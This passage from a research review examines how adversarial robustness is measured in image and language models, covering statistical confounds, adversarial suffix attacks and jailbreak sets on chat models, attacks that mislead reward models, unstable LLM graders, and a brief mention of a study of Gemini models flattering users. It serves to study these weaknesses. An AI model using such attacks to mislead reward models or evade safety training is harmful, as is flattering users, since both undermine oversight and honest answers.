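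Of these images, the altered digits are the most like ordinary adversarial examples. Even though participants could not choose the original digit, they chose the network's answer only slightly more often than chance. There is little sign that people see the new class in attacks on an undefended network like this one.

### What score should a perfect model get?

If an attack within the budget can change the label people give to a share v of the test images, a model that always agrees with people can have a robust accuracy of at most 1 − v. If we count all 727 invalid images as label changes, v is 7.3% and the limit on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 92.7%. The true limit could be lower, because other changes to the images might make more of them invalid, or somewhat higher, because some of the 727 may have been unclear before the attack.

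*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. It proves that when classes overlap, some error is unavoidable, and that the minimum error is higher under attack than on clean images.

So 100% is the wrong goal for this benchmark. A model that scored 98% would probably be insensitive to changes that people can see, as the certified MNIST model was, and its answers might match people's less often than those of a model that scored 92%. This problem barely affects today's rankings, however, because people could still recognise 1,902 (72%) of the 2,629 images that Bartoldson's model got wrong.

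Deleting the invalid images only partly solves the problem. The attack produces different images for each model, so a fair comparison would need new human judgements for every model. If people check only the images that a model gets wrong, its score can only rise, and they would miss cases where the model kept its original answer even though the class had really changed. Smaller attack budgets would produce fewer invalid images but also make the test easier.

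### Attacks that check the label with people

Some recent studies ask people about the attacked images instead of relying on a norm. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, study unrestricted attacks, which may recolour or redraw parts of a picture with no limit on pixel changes. By their definition, such an attack succeeds only if three conditions hold:

- the label that most people choose stays the same;
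- the model's answer differs from that label;
- people's average rating of how modified the image looks stays within a set tolerance of the rating for real images.

They tested six published attacks with 346 participants, and all six failed the last condition. The labels can still be right, since people can notice odd colours and still recognise a dog. GPT-4o consistently flagged the altered images from only four of the six attacks, so it can help with screening but can't replace people. The team released about 7,000 attacked images, along with 3,000 real ones and more than 34,000 human ratings.

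Zimmerli and colleagues tested six people on one of the geometric patterns from their study of training data, and accuracy stayed above 93% at every difficulty level. The test used only ten easily distinguished categories, with 25 images per level, so it supports the labels for those categories but doesn't show whether people could still tell apart the many similar dog breeds in full ImageNet.

Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, try to attack an image while keeping its original label correct. They add a less prominent second object to the background, which absorbs part of the change that would otherwise distort the main subject. In a blinded study, people still saw the original subject as the main content of successfully attacked images. In one version, though, the added object belongs to the attack's target category, so a classifier that outputs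 that category is naming something that really is in the picture. Whether this counts as a mistake depends on which object the label is supposed to describe.

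## What can create or hide these correlations?

The attack, the way researchers score it, the models they test and the statistics they use can each create a correlation across models or hide a real relation.

### Attacks that are too weak or too strong

A weak attack makes every model look more robust than it is, but by different amounts. If the overestimate grows with accuracy, it creates a correlation. Suppose four networks have accuracies of 76%, 78%, 80% and 82%, and a change of size 1.0 is enough to fool any of them. The smallest changes that a short attack finds are 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, respectively. The correlation between accuracy and measured robustness is then 1, although all four networks are equally robust.

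The survey of 283 models by Linsley and colleagues is the most exposed to this problem, because its attack took only three steps. The problem is probably real, since the modern training recipe tested by Hesse and colleagues improved robustness far more under weak attacks than under AutoAttack.

An attack with many steps can also be weak. Gavrikov and Keuper ran 40 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5/255, but reported a step size of 2/255, four times the budget. Every step therefore moves each value it changes to one end of its allowed range, so the attack can't settle on a value in between.

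Gradient masking inflates scores in the same way. Hoak and colleagues left out the affected VOneNets, but these were some of the models designed to be most like the brain, so leaving them out makes a real link harder to detect.

Large perturbation budgets hide differences in robustness rather than creating them. Suppose three ordinary networks have clean accuracies of 70%, 75% and 80%, and their accuracy falls linearly to zero at budgets of 1/255, 2/255 and 3/255 respectively. At any budget of 3/255 or more, all three have zero accuracy, even though they differ in robustness at smaller budgets.

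| Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 0.5/255 | Accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 35% | 0% |
| 75% | 56% | 0% |
| 80% | 67% | 0% |

Clean and robust accuracy have a correlation of 0.98 at the small attack budget, but at the usual ImageNet budget, robust accuracy varies too little across models to show a correlation. Hoak's team chose a small budget for this reason, as did Gavrikov and Keuper.

### Image size

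An ℓ2 distance depends on how many values the image contains. If every value changes by δ, then for an image n pixels on a side

ℓ2 distance = √(3n² · δ²) = √3 · n · δ

A change of 1/255 in every value has a length of 1.52 at 224 pixels and 2.28 at 336 pixels. The second is 1.5 times as long, although both changes are equally faint.

Linsley and colleagues didn't correct their ℓ2 distances for image size. EVA-giant, which matched the ℓ2 tolerance of their adversarially trained ResNet-50s, takes images 336 pixels wide. If the ResNet-50s used the standard 224 pixels, EVA-giant withstood a change only about two thirds as large per pixel value. Image size doesn't distort ℓ∞ distances in this way, so a clear ℓ∞ result would settle how much it matters. The survey's ℓ∞ correlation can't settle this because its value is in doubt.

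Su and colleagues corrected for image size by dividing each ℓ2 distance by the number of pixels. This is right for a squared distance but overcorrects for an unsquared one, which is what the paper describes. When image width increases from 224 to 336 pixels, the unsquared distance grows 1.5 times and the number of pixels 2.25 times, so an equally robust network would score a third lower.

NASNet, the most accurate network in that survey, takes images of 331 pixels, so the correction probably makes it look about a third less robust than it is. That is too little to explain the trend under the Carlini-Wagner attack, where AlexNet tolerated several times as much distortion as NASNet. The ℓ∞ trend is unaffected. But the trend in the CLEVER scores is much weaker, with NASNet's score on the fitted line about half of AlexNet's. If the team also divided these scores by the number of pixels, undoing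 the excess correction would raise NASNet's score to about three quarters of AlexNet's.

### Which images count

Researchers also have to decide what to do with images that a model gets wrong before any attack. Suppose model A classifies 60 out of 100 images correctly and tolerates a change of 2.0 on each of those 60. Model B matches it on those images and also classifies 20 harder ones correctly, but tolerates a change of only 0.5 on each of the 20.

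| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 60% | 80% |
| Average tolerance, leaving out errors | 2.00 | 1.63 |
| Average tolerance, counting errors as zero | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| Robust accuracy at a budget of 1.0 | 60% | 60% |
| Share of correct answers kept at 1.0 | 100% | 75% |

B is never worse than A on any image, yet it looks less robust, more robust or equally robust depending on the score.

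The two surveys of accuracy and tolerance used different rules for images that a model already misclassifies. Su and colleagues left these images out, which counts against accurate models, and found that accurate models were easier to fool. In the procedure published by Linsley and colleagues, the images stay in, and the binary search shrinks to the smallest budget allowed, so the model's tolerance on them is recorded as nearly zero. This favours accurate models, and the team found that accurate models were harder to fool. Each rule therefore biases the survey towards the result it found. Su's team repeated the analysis on images that every model classified correctly, and the trend held. Linsley's team reported no such check.

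Robust accuracy has a similar built-in link to clean accuracy:

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × share of correct answers that survive

A model with 80% clean accuracy that keeps 50% of its correct answers under attack has 40% robust accuracy. A model with 60% clean accuracy that keeps 60% of its correct answers has 36% robust accuracy, although an attack is less likely to overturn its correct answers.

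Four of Gavrikov and Keuper's adversarially trained networks differ only in the ℓ∞ budget used in training, and all were tested against the same small attack.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 72.0% | 66.4% | 92.2% |
| 2/255 | 69.1% | 65.3% | 94.4% |
| 4/255 | 63.9% | 61.2% | 95.9% |
| 8/255 | 54.5% | 52.6% | 96.4% |

By accuracy under attack, the first network is the most robust and the last is the least. By share kept, the order is reversed.

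Hesse and colleagues divided by clean accuracy, while Hoak's team did not. Dividing can in turn put accurate models at a disadvantage. In the example above, model B keeps a smaller share of its correct classifications than A only because it also classified some difficult images correctly. Comparing models on images that all of them get right avoids both problems, although those images tend to be easy.

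### A test set chosen against one network

ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong, so any network that makes similar mistakes to that ResNet-50 is at a disadvantage on it.

Suppose a ResNet-50 is wrong on 30 of 100 photographs, and these 30 become the test set. Two other networks are also wrong on 30 of the original 100. One resembles the ResNet-50 and shares 24 of its mistakes, so it classifies 6 of the 30 test photographs correctly, or 20%. The other shares only 12, so it classifies 18 correctly, or 60%. The difference comes entirely from how much each network resembles the ResNet-50.

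Results from Gavrikov and Keuper show part of this effect. The original ResNet-50 correctly classifies 0.03% of ImageNet-A, about two of its 7,500 photographs. Another ResNet-50, trained separately and almost equally accurate on ImageNet, gets 1.85% right, or about 139. Some of the difficulty is therefore specific to the original network's trained parameters. The photographs are also hard for other reasons, since the second network still misclassifies 98% of them. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe does better, classifying 16.7% correctly.

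The same bias may help to explain why networks with average human agreement did worst on ImageNet-A in the survey by Sucholutsky and Griffiths.

### Mixing ordinary and robust models

Adversarial training lowers accuracy and greatly increases robustness, so a survey that includes both kinds of model can show a trend that exists in neither. Suppose it contains these eight:

| Training | Accuracies | Tolerances |
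|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70, 75, 80, 85% | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 |
| Adversarial | 50, 55, 60, 65% | 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 |

Within each group, the correlation between accuracy and tolerance is +1. Across all eight models it is about −0.75, because the difference between the groups is much larger than the differences within them. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

The same thing happens in real data. Of the 48 networks that Gavrikov and Keuper tested, 15 belong to a series with increasing amounts of adversarial training. Among the other 33, which were trained without attacks, the rank correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD is 0.48. Across all 48 it is −0.25, which is too weak to be statistically significant. Gavrikov and Keuper report no correlation between ImageNet accuracy and robustness across all 48, but combining the networks hides the moderate positive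 correlation among the 33.

A few robust models can be enough to produce such a reversal. The three ordinary networks, with clean accuracies of 70%, 75% and 80%, all have zero accuracy under an attack of 4/255. Adding one adversarially trained network with 64% clean and 35% robust accuracy gives a correlation of −0.80, which is due entirely to that network. A few robust networks can also strengthen a correlation, as in the VOneNet team's survey of V1 similarity. Rank correlations limit the effect of a single extreme value, but a whole group of models that lies apart from the rest can still skew the result.

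Hoak's survey also pooled the two kinds of model. Analysing them separately could show a stronger link between human agreement and robustness than the team found, or no link.

### Families of related models

Public model libraries contain many versions of the same design. Linsley's survey includes 28 versions of XCiT and 22 of RegNet. Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that models from the same family often had similar scores for both human agreement and learning from few examples. A second version of a model adds less information than an unrelated model, so the usual formulas overstate the precision of the results.

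Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

effective sample size = N / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Here N is the number of observations, m is the average number in each group, and ρ is the intra-class correlation, which is 0 if members of a group are no more alike than members of different groups and 1 if they are identical. For example, *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of how readily Gemini models flatter their users, collected 8,830 responses from only 350 prompts. With a ρ of 0.171, the design effect was 5.15, so the responses carried as much information as about 1,716 independent ones.

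For a correlation between two scores, ρ is roughly the product of their intra-class correlations. Suppose a survey's models come in families of ten, and accuracy and robustness each have an intra-class correlation of 0.7. Then ρ is about 0.5 and the design effect is 5.5, so 283 models give about as much information as 51 independent ones. A correlation of 0.70 would still be clearly positive, but its 95% confidence interval would widen from 0.64–0.75 to 0.53–0.82.

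Weak correlations lose significance more easily. With the same design effect, Sucholutsky and Griffiths's 491 networks would count as about 89 independent ones, and a correlation would need to reach about 0.21 to be significant. Their correlations between ImageNet-A accuracy and distance from average agreement range from 0.11 to 0.24, so most would not be significant. These family sizes and intra-class correlations are only illustrative, but neither survey reports a correction.

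A family of similar networks can also create much of a correlation. Ten of the 33 networks that gave the correlation of 0.48 use modern training recipes, and nine of those ten come from a single software library. These ten are among the most accurate networks, and most of them score fairly well under the attack. Without them the correlation drops to 0.30, which is not significant for 23 networks. Modern recipes look better under weak attacks, so a weak attack may have increased this family's effect on the correlation.

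Developers often start from someone else's trained parameters, and a model's name doesn't always show this. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes statistical tests of whether two models started from separate random parameters. In 210 pairs drawn from 21 language models, the tests found every related pair. Similar checks could help with vision models. Reznik and colleagues relied on published information to exclude models related to the ones they had used to make their images. Three of the excluded models were built from the trained parameters of the image-making models.

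### Narrow ranges and noisy scores

A relation is harder to see when the models in a survey are all alike. If the range of one quantity shrinks while the underlying relation and the scatter around it stay the same, a correlation r becomes

r′ = r · u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where u is the new standard deviation divided by the old one. A correlation of 0.70 falls to 0.44 when the spread is halved and to 0.24 when it is a quarter as large.

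Comparing only highly robust models can hide a relation, because correlations tend to be weaker across a narrow range. Reznik and colleagues compared 17 such models, too few for a correlation of 0.44 to be significant, so they could have missed a relation that would give 0.70 across a range twice as wide. Including tiny or barely trained networks can instead make a relation look more useful than it is. Those networks do badly at everything, so a survey that includes them will usually find a strong correlation, but that correlation is little help in choosing between two good networks.

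Random error in the scores also weakens correlations. The expected observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no random error. If the true correlation is 0.50 and the reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.8, the expected observed correlation is about 0.35. Human-agreement scores based on few images or participants are the most likely to have this problem, so a weak correlation with them may be due to random error in the scores.

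### Controlling for accuracy

Accurate models may be both more robust and more human-like, so researchers often want to know what remains of a link once accuracy is held constant. With A for human agreement, R for robustness and C for clean accuracy, the partial correlation is

r(A,R | C) = ( r(A,R) − r(A,C) · r(R,C) ) / √( (1 − r(A,C)²) · (1 − r(R,C)²) )

Suppose human agreement has a correlation of 0.5 with robustness and 0.6 with accuracy, and robustness and accuracy have a correlation of 0.7. In the partial correlation formula, the numerator is 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.08 and the denominator is about 0.57. Controlling for accuracy therefore reduces the correlation between human agreement and robustness from 0.5 to about 0.14.

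Whether that is the right answer depends on what causes what, and the formula can't tell. The table gives three possibilities.

| What happens | r(A,C) | r(R,C) | r(A,R) | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy raises both agreement and robustness | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Agreement raises accuracy, which raises robustness | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Agreement raises accuracy, and robustness lowers it | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.33 |

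In the first row, the partial correlation gives the right impression, since making a model more human-like would not make it more robust. In the second, it would, through its effect on accuracy. Controlling for accuracy hides this effect, even though the four numbers are the same in both rows.

In the last row, agreement and robustness are unrelated, but controlling for accuracy creates a correlation between them. This happens because a robust model can reach a given accuracy only if something else, such as greater human agreement, makes up for the accuracy lost to robustness. The same could happen in any survey that includes adversarially trained models, so a partial correlation is safer when computed on ordinary models alone.

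ImageNet accuracy is also an imperfect measure of a model's general quality, so controlling for it removes only part of the confounding. Suppose quality has a correlation of 0.7 with both agreement and robustness, and nothing else connects them. Agreement and robustness then have a correlation of 0.49. If accuracy has a correlation of 0.9 with quality, its correlation with each of the other two is 0.63, and controlling for it leaves a partial correlation of 0.15 between them. Imperfect control could therefore explain a good part of the smaller partial correlations that Sucholutsky and Griffiths found on ImageNet-A, which start at 0.20.

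### Many tests

A correlation counts as significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. Hoak and colleagues used 105 benchmarks and three budgets, which give 315 correlations. If none of the benchmarks were related to robustness, we would still expect about 16 of the 315 correlations to be significant.

These false results would tend to cluster, because a model's robust accuracies at neighbouring budgets are similar and many of the benchmarks are variations on the same test. A benchmark that passes by chance at one budget is likely to pass at the next, and similar benchmarks may pass too, so a consistent pattern across budgets is weaker evidence than it looks.

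The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 315 tests, each result must be significant at about 0.016%. For 144 independent models, that requires a correlation of about 0.31, compared with 0.16 for a single test. The strongest benchmarks, whose correlations seem to reach at most 0.4, might meet this threshold, but many weaker ones would not. The real threshold is higher because the models are related to one another.

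The effect is easier to see in Hoak's nine average scores, because the team published a p-value for each (the probability of a relation at least that strong arising by chance). Five were below 0.05, but only three were below 0.0056, the Bonferroni limit for nine tests: the neural average at the smallest budget and the engineering average at the two smaller budgets. The behavioural average at the smallest budget was above the limit, with a p-value of 0.0087.

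The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Reznik's team used, is less strict. It limits the expected share of false results among those accepted. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the k-th of m with 0.05 · k/m, and accepts all results up to the last one that is within its limit. The behavioural average ranks fourth and falls within its limit of 0.022, so it is accepted. The next p-value, 0.0315, exceeds its limit of 0.028. The only direct evidence in that survey for a link between average behavioural agreement and robustness therefore depends on the choice of correction.

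### Holding the architecture fixed

One way to remove confounds is to hold as much as possible constant. Gavrikov and Keuper used only ResNet-50s, excluding any with even small changes, such as a different activation function, and any trained on outside data. They ran every test themselves with the same image preparation at 224 pixels, because they had found that some researchers copied published scores produced under different conditions. The models differed in how they were trained, with methods that included various ways of altering the images, learning without labels, adversarial training and modern training recipes.

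One study compared robustness with three traits on which networks and people differ: shape bias, reliance on coarse or fine detail, and the width of the frequency band they use to recognise objects. Many correlations from earlier studies disappeared when it compared only networks with the same architecture.

A strong preference for shape, or shape bias, isn't enough to make a network robust, at least when it comes from training on repainted pictures. A ResNet-50 trained only on pictures repainted in artistic styles had a shape bias of 0.81, compared with the original network's 0.21. It was also the least robust of all 48 networks, with 12.3% accuracy under attack compared with the original's 18.4%. Its low clean accuracy of 60% doesn't explain this, because it also kept a smaller share of its correct answers under attack. A network trained with NoisyMix, which mixes training images and adds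 noise to them, had a shape bias of only 0.32 but 50.7% accuracy under attack, the highest of any network outside the adversarial-training series.

Among the adversarially trained networks, Gavrikov and Keuper found that robustness peaked at a shape bias of about 0.5. The peak is probably a result of measuring robustness as accuracy under attack. Networks trained against stronger attacks had a higher shape bias but lower clean accuracy, which reduced their accuracy under attack. The share of correct answers that networks kept under attack continued to rise with shape bias up to 0.72. This doesn't show that shape bias caused the robustness, since the strength of the attacks used in training affected both.

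Gavrikov and Keuper also tested whether low contrast alone explains the wider frequency band that Subramanian's team found after adversarial training. They divided each network's accuracy on the noisy low-contrast pictures by its accuracy on the same pictures without noise. Before this correction, the adversarially trained networks had impossible bandwidths of more than 11,000 octaves, because their accuracy was too low everywhere for the test to work. After it, the band still widened from 5.7 octaves with no adversarial training to 7.9 at the largest ℓ2 training budget, so low contrast doesn't explain the whole effect.

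Fixing the architecture leaves other confounds in place. A modern training recipe can change the duration, the loss and the treatment of images at once. As Gavrikov and Keuper point out, the adversarially trained networks shared every setting except the attack, so they may follow an unusually tidy trend. A result for ResNet-50 also may not hold for transformers. Gavrikov and Keuper did test one transformer architecture, ViT-B/16, but with few networks.

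The later matched comparisons by Hesse and colleagues cover many more architectures, but the pairs do not always match exactly. For instance, DINOv2 cuts an image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, while the transformers it was compared with use 16 by 16. The comparisons also rely on networks that other people trained, often with different amounts of data.

### What a better survey would look like

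In a better survey, researchers would train their own networks. They could combine six architectures with four ordinary training methods and train each combination from three random starting points, for 72 networks in total. They would use the same images at the same resolution for every network. Repeating each combination would show how much scores vary by chance, which Reznik and colleagues could not measure because they had only one trained copy of each model. The researchers would also train a second set of networks adversarially, with several training budgets per architecture, and analyse the two sets separately before combining them.

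Each network would then be tested with AutoAttack at a range of budgets, from very small ones up to 4/255, and with an adaptive attack wherever there were signs of gradient masking. Publishing the smallest successful change for every image would let readers calculate any of the scores above. The main comparison would use the images that all networks classify correctly, and a second analysis would use every image. If ImageNet-A were included, it should be paired with a set of hard photographs chosen without reference to any of the networks.

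Researchers should measure agreement with humans in several ways, including similarity judgements, error consistency and maps of important features, each with a noise ceiling. These tests should use different images from the adversarial attacks. Researchers would name a few predictions in advance and use the remaining benchmarks to look for new hypotheses, which they would then test on architectures they had set aside.

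The statistics should account for the fact that related networks are not independent. Reznik's team estimated its uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new random samples of both participants and images. A survey of this kind would also draw random samples of architectures, so that one large family would not dominate the result. Sample size is the hardest requirement to meet. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 four times out of five takes about 85 independent models, and detecting a correlation of 0.2 takes about 194. With a design effect of 5.5, meaning that relatedness multiplies the required sample by 5.5, detecting even the 0.3 correlation would take more than 460 networks. Adding new architectures is therefore more useful than adding versions of the same one.

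Even a perfect survey could only show which properties go together. To learn whether agreement with human judgements makes a network robust, researchers would have to vary that agreement directly. They could train copies of one network with increasing weight on matching human judgements, then train a second series the same way but with the human data shuffled between images. If robustness rose with the weight only in the first series, the likely cause would be the human information rather than the extra term in the loss.

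## Does the same hold for language models?

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and swapping one token for another is nearly always a visible change. The closest equivalent to a faint pixel pattern is a lookalike letter, such as a Cyrillic "е" in place of a Latin "e". Most attacks on text add words or rewrite existing ones, so the perturbation budget limits how many tokens can be added or how far the meaning can shift.

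Adding words to a text rarely changes the right answer. As *Does robustness improve with scale?* points out, a spam email is still spam with a few extra tokens at the end. But when a text is reworded, someone has to judge whether its meaning has changed. In *Brittlebench* (2026), a test of how models cope with reworded prompts, human annotators agreed with one another on this about 89% of the time. So some apparent errors on reworded text may be reasonable answers to a slightly different question.

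Accuracy is also harder to define, because a language model does many tasks. Researchers often combine its results on many tests into one capability score.

### Capability and fixed sets of adversarial questions

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, built a capability score for 26 openly available chat models, such as versions of Llama and Mixtral. They used 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and proceeded as follows:

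1. Rescale the results on each test to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 results that varies most between models.
3. Take that sum as the model's capability score.

The score captured 70.8% of the variation in the 12 tests. It ranged from −7.56 for a model with half a billion parameters to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. If all 12 weights were equal, each would be 1/√12, or 0.29, and a score of 4.85 would mean that Mixtral averaged 1.4 standard deviations above the mean across the tests.

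The team then calculated the Spearman correlation between capability and several measures of robustness. For the vision models in the last two rows, ImageNet accuracy replaces the capability score.

| Test | Content | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Reasoning questions that people wrote to fool older models | 0.815 |
| AdvGLUE | Standard language questions, altered to fool older models | 0.655 |
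| AdvGLUE++ | Similar questions, altered to fool early chat models | 0.458 |
| Three sets of jailbreaks | Prompts meant to make a model answer harmful requests | −0.284 to −0.428 |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong | 0.979 |
| PGD at 8/255 | Perturbations computed for each network | −0.418 |

Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on fixed adversarial tests tend to correlate with general capability, while robustness to attacks that adapt to the model correlates with it much less. There is good reason to expect this, because a question that fooled one model in 2019 is just a hard question for a later model, and more capable models answer more hard questions correctly. An attack made anew for each model can target whatever weakness that model has. ANLI would then resemble ImageNet-A, and attacks fitted to a language model would resemble PGD.

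The AdvGLUE result supports the first half of this explanation. Scores on the unaltered questions behind AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ correlate with capability at 0.617, about the same as AdvGLUE's 0.655. So the correlation comes from the questions themselves, and altering them did little to weaken it.

The evidence for the second half is poor. The three jailbreak sets are transfer attacks, whose creators prepared the prompts in advance using other models, so they are as fixed as ANLI. They differ from ANLI in their scoring, which counts refusals rather than correct answers. Whether a model refuses depends heavily on how its developer trained it, and a more capable model may also be better at doing what a harmful prompt asks. With 26 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.39 to be statistically significant, and only one of the three sets has a correlation that high.

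PGD is the only attack in the table that adapts to each model, but Ren's team ran it on different networks from those in the ImageNet-A row. The ImageNet-A networks had ordinary training, while nearly all the PGD networks had adversarial training. Of the 64 PGD networks on the published list, 52 come from four ResNet designs, most of them trained at a series of increasing budgets. Such a series tends to produce a negative correlation by itself, so the gap between 0.979 and −0.418 combines the effects of the attack and the training.

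### Size alone helps unreliably

A cleaner test is to run the same adaptive attack on language models that differ mainly in size. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) did this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, using models from the Pythia family (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and the Qwen2.5 family (0.5 billion to 14 billion). They turned each model into a text classifier by replacing its last layer and training it on 20,000 examples of a task. Their main attack runs a separate search for each text, using the model's gradients to choose ten tokens to add to the end.

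They measured the attack success rate among texts that the model had classified correctly, so high clean accuracy does not automatically give a model an advantage. The table shows three of the six tasks for Pythia. Attack strength varied between tasks, so success rates can be compared only within a row.

| Task | Clean accuracy, smallest and largest model | Attack success as models grow |
|---|---|---|
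| Is this film review positive? | 86.1%, 95.5% | Falls from almost 100% to below 20% |
| Is the first word longer than the second? | 87.6%, 96.0% | No clear change |
| Is this email spam? | 98.0%, 99.0% | Higher at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million |

On the first two tasks, the larger models gained eight or nine points of accuracy, but they became harder to fool only on film reviews. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat harder to fool on film reviews and on judging which of two answers is more harmless, but not on spam.

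In one further test, larger Qwen2.5 chat models were consistently better at refusing harmful requests under attack. Unlike the classifiers, these models had already had safety training, and Howe and colleagues think that larger models learn more from each safety training example.

### Adversarial training on text

Howe and colleagues also trained the classifiers adversarially. In each round, they added 200 newly attacked texts to a pool, then trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from unattacked data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

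Accuracy on unattacked text usually stayed the same or improved, whereas image classifiers nearly always lose some accuracy. A likely reason is that the attack leaves the original text intact, while an attack on an image changes the evidence the classifier uses. The language model can learn to ignore a string of odd tokens at the end and still use all the evidence it used before.

In the latest version of the study, larger models need fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but more computing power, because each round takes more. If they start out more robust than small models, they keep that lead but do not extend it. *Does robustness improve with scale?*, which summarises an earlier version, says more broadly that larger models benefit more from adversarial training, which could overstate the advantage of size.

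Larger models did stay more robust when the attack tokens were moved. After training against tokens at the end of the text, the larger Pythia models kept most of their robustness to tokens inserted 90% of the way through, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably withstood tokens placed at the beginning, which suggests that the robustness the models learned depended partly on the tokens' position.

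The study also compared what attackers and defenders have to spend. For a model of fixed size, the computing power an attacker needs for a 2% success rate grows roughly as

attack compute ∝ (adversarial-training compute)ˢ, with s below 1

If s were 0.5, doubling the defender's spending would raise the attacker's costs by only 41%. Every model size in the study had an s below 1, so attackers had the advantage. But larger models were more expensive to attack, and if that trend continues, defenders could eventually have the advantage. That possibility is an extrapolation from classifiers and a small set of attacks.

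### Reward models and rewording

A reward model scores a language model's answers, usually after training on people's ratings or preferences. Developers use these scores to train chat models, so a chat model can learn bad behaviour from a reward model that is easy to mislead. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested ten leading reward models on pairs of answers, measuring accuracy as the share of pairs in which the model scored the better answer higher.

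The team then applied 28 kinds of edit that should leave the order unchanged, including paraphrases, typos, extra quotation marks and renamed variables in code. Models of every type and size lost accuracy, some falling below chance. Among the seven models that score each answer separately, the one most accurate on the original pairs still ranked first after 10 of the 28 edits. If original accuracy were no guide, it would be expected to rank first after about four.

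In the mathematics pairs, the correct answer always appeared in a box and the wrong one always followed a heading. Swapping the two formats could cut accuracy from above 95% to 73%, so some of the original accuracy came from a learned preference for boxes rather than an ability to judge mathematics.

To make a reward model more stable, Wu and colleagues trained it to minimise

(R(x, y) − s)² + α · (R(x, y) − R(x, ỹ))²

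where R is the model's score for answer y to prompt x, s is the human rating, and ỹ is a paraphrase of y. The first term rewards agreement with people and the second rewards stability, with α setting the balance, much like β in TRADES. But TRADES searches for the worst change within the budget, while this method uses whatever paraphrase another language model happened to write.

| Type of pair | Original pairs, standard → stable | Edited pairs, standard → stable |
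|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% |

The trade-off seen in image classifiers also appears here. Accuracy on the original pairs falls in every row, by 1.7 to 5.7 points, and accuracy on edited pairs rises in three of the four rows. Some of the accuracy the stable model lost may matter little, if it came from quirks of the test like the boxes. When the team used each reward model to choose chat answers or to train a model to write them, an automated judge preferred the stable version's results in up to 59% of comparisons.

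None of the edits came from a search for a particular model's weaknesses. Wu and colleagues expect such a search to do more damage, so these figures probably understate how easily an attacker could mislead a reward model.

### Automated graders

Developers also ask general-purpose language models to grade other models' answers. On ordinary inputs, the best of these graders agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports an average κ of 0.801 between human raters and values of 0.781 to 0.816 for the graders it classes as human-like.

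That agreement does not guarantee a stable verdict. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had five models grade the same items under five wordings of the same instructions. When the wording stayed the same, a model's repeated grades agreed with each other (κ = 0.89). Across wordings, the average κ was 0.40 in the paper's main table but 0.24 in its text. Ten human annotators given the same reworded instructions reached a κ of 0.80.

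If anything, the comparison favours the models, because the human figure includes disagreement between different people, while each model was compared only with itself. However, a separate group of annotators rated the wordings' equivalence at 76 out of 100, so some of the changed grades may reflect real differences in the instructions. Stability was much higher for checking whether an answer follows from the evidence (0.69) than for rating open-ended answers (0.28).

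Subasic and colleagues say the problem affects newer models too, but they base this on how often GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 give the same grades. Two models could agree closely and still both change their grades when the wording changes.

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured accuracy and stability separately for 25 graders, using 880 items with human labels. They asked for each verdict twice with identical wording and again with different wording, then subtracted the second rate of agreement from the first. Claude Haiku, for example, gave the same coherence rating 99.8% of the time with identical wording and 79.2% with different wording, a drop of 20.6 points.

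| Task | Average loss from rewording | Graders above the accuracy threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points | 6 of 25 (threshold 40%) |
| Decide whether a statement is true | 5.7 points | 21 of 25 (75%) |
| Pick the answer people preferred | 4.5 points | 24 of 25 (65%) |
| Pick the more relevant passage | 3.4 points | 25 of 25 (70%) |

Rewording matters most on the tasks that graders find hardest. The five-point scale explains much of the coherence result, because a small shift in judgement is enough to change a rating. When the team reduced the ratings to high or low, the loss fell to 7.4 points.

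Accuracy and stability also seem to go together across graders. On each task, the most accurate of the 25 graders ranked between first and sixth for giving the same verdict under both wordings. Part of this is automatic, because on a yes-or-no task, a grader with accuracy a under each wording must give the same verdict on at least a fraction 2a − 1 of the items. That minimum is 92% at 96% accuracy and 50% at 75% accuracy.

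Larger Qwen3 models were not consistently more stable than smaller ones. The versions with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters lost 6.0, 4.2 and 4.4 points on true-or-false statements, and 3.2, 0.4 and 3.6 points on relevance.

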